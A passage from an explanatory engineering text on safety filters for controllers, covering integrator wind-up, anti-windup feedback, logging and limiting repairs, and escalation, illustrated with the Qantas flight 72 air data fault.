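The error stays at 10, so *I* grows by 0.2 every second and reaches 4 after 20 seconds. Then the truck turns off and the filter stops intervening. The controller commands 6 metres per second squared, and the engine delivers its maximum of 3. When the car reaches its set speed, *I* is still above 4, and it shrinks only while the car is above that speed. Without air resistance, the car reaches about 44 metres per second (158 kilometres an hour) before it slows down. If *I* had stayed at zero behind the truck, the peak would have been about 32. Engineers call this integrator wind-up.

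The standard remedy is to report the command actually sent, *u*<sub>sent</sub>, back to the controller. The controller can then freeze the integral while the two commands differ, or it can correct the integral continuously by changing it at the rate

0.02*e* + (*u*<sub>sent</sub> − *u*)/*T*

where *T* is a time that the designer chooses. With *T* = 1 second, the controller's request behind the truck settles at 0.2 instead of climbing to 6, so the car starts gently when the road clears.

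A filter added to someone else's closed software may be unable to send this report. The shielded arbiter described earlier had a similar problem because it waited for a data transfer that the shield had blocked. A neural network that retains its previous commands may develop the same mismatch even if it has no integral to freeze. Its designers can give it the command that was actually sent, but they then have to train and test it with that input.

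### Faults that stay hidden

On 12 September 2006, two years before the accident on Qantas flight 72, the same air data unit had failed in the same way on the same aircraft. False stall warnings came and went for 30 minutes, but the filter worked as intended and the crew reported no effect on the flight path. The ATSB found that this kind of unit worked normally again after someone switched it off and on, and the unit was in the same aircraft in 2008. The false warnings were a sign of the fault in 2006, but the filter prevented a change in flight path, which nobody could have overlooked. By design, the pilots also received no message if the computers rejected a unit for disagreeing with the other two, so a crew could fly on with two usable units and assume that it had three.

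The first precaution is to log every repair, including the original command, the replacement, the rule that applied and the sensor readings. Engineers can then look for the cause after the flight, or use the recorded states to retrain a network, as Yu and colleagues do with the violations their monitor finds. Without a log, a repair function can become an excuse for leaving a bad controller in service. Hobbs and colleagues stress that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

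Alerting the crew to every repair could distract them. On Qantas flight 72, the crew received so many messages and warning sounds, most of them spurious, that they could not clear them and found them seriously distracting. It seems better to log every repair but alert the crew only when repairs change what the crew should do or what protection remains.

The second precaution is a limit on repairs, and it matters whether the limit counts how long a fault lasts or how often it occurs. The A330's computers rejected a unit only if it was wrong for more than one second without a break. The spikes were shorter, so the faulty unit stayed in use for two minutes before the first dive. A limit on the number of spikes might have removed it in time, but a limit set too low could also reject a healthy unit and leave the aircraft with fewer units to compare.

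A designer can set such a limit from test results. Suppose a controller that issues one command per second needed one repair in every 10,000 commands during testing, an average of 0.36 per hour. If repairs occur independently, five or more in one hour should happen about once in 27,000 hours, so that many would be good evidence that something has changed. A fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would still reach a limit of five by chance about 11 times a year. Real repairs also come in clusters, because one difficult encounter can trigger several in a row. Counting separate episodes is therefore more sensible than counting single commands.

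When the limit is reached, the system must respond with something better than another repair. The flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed has several layers of protection. The filter makes small corrections to the neural network's commands. If the aircraft still leaves a restricted range of flight conditions, automatic safety trips switch off both the network and its filter, and the aircraft returns to its normal flying qualities. A safety pilot can take over at any time, and has room to recover because the restricted range is smaller than the aircraft's real limits. A switch at this level should normally latch, meaning that the backup stays in control until specified conditions are met. Otherwise the faulty controller could regain control after every good second and restart the count.

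Escalation helps only if the next layer does not rely on the same faulty component. On Qantas flight 72, the first dive caused the flight control computers to detect an inconsistency, and a second computer took over the elevators. It read the same faulty air data unit and commanded another dive less than three minutes later. During that dive the system escalated again to alternate law, which removed one of the two protective functions that had been pushing the nose down. The second dive was milder, with the nose about 3.5 degrees below the horizon.
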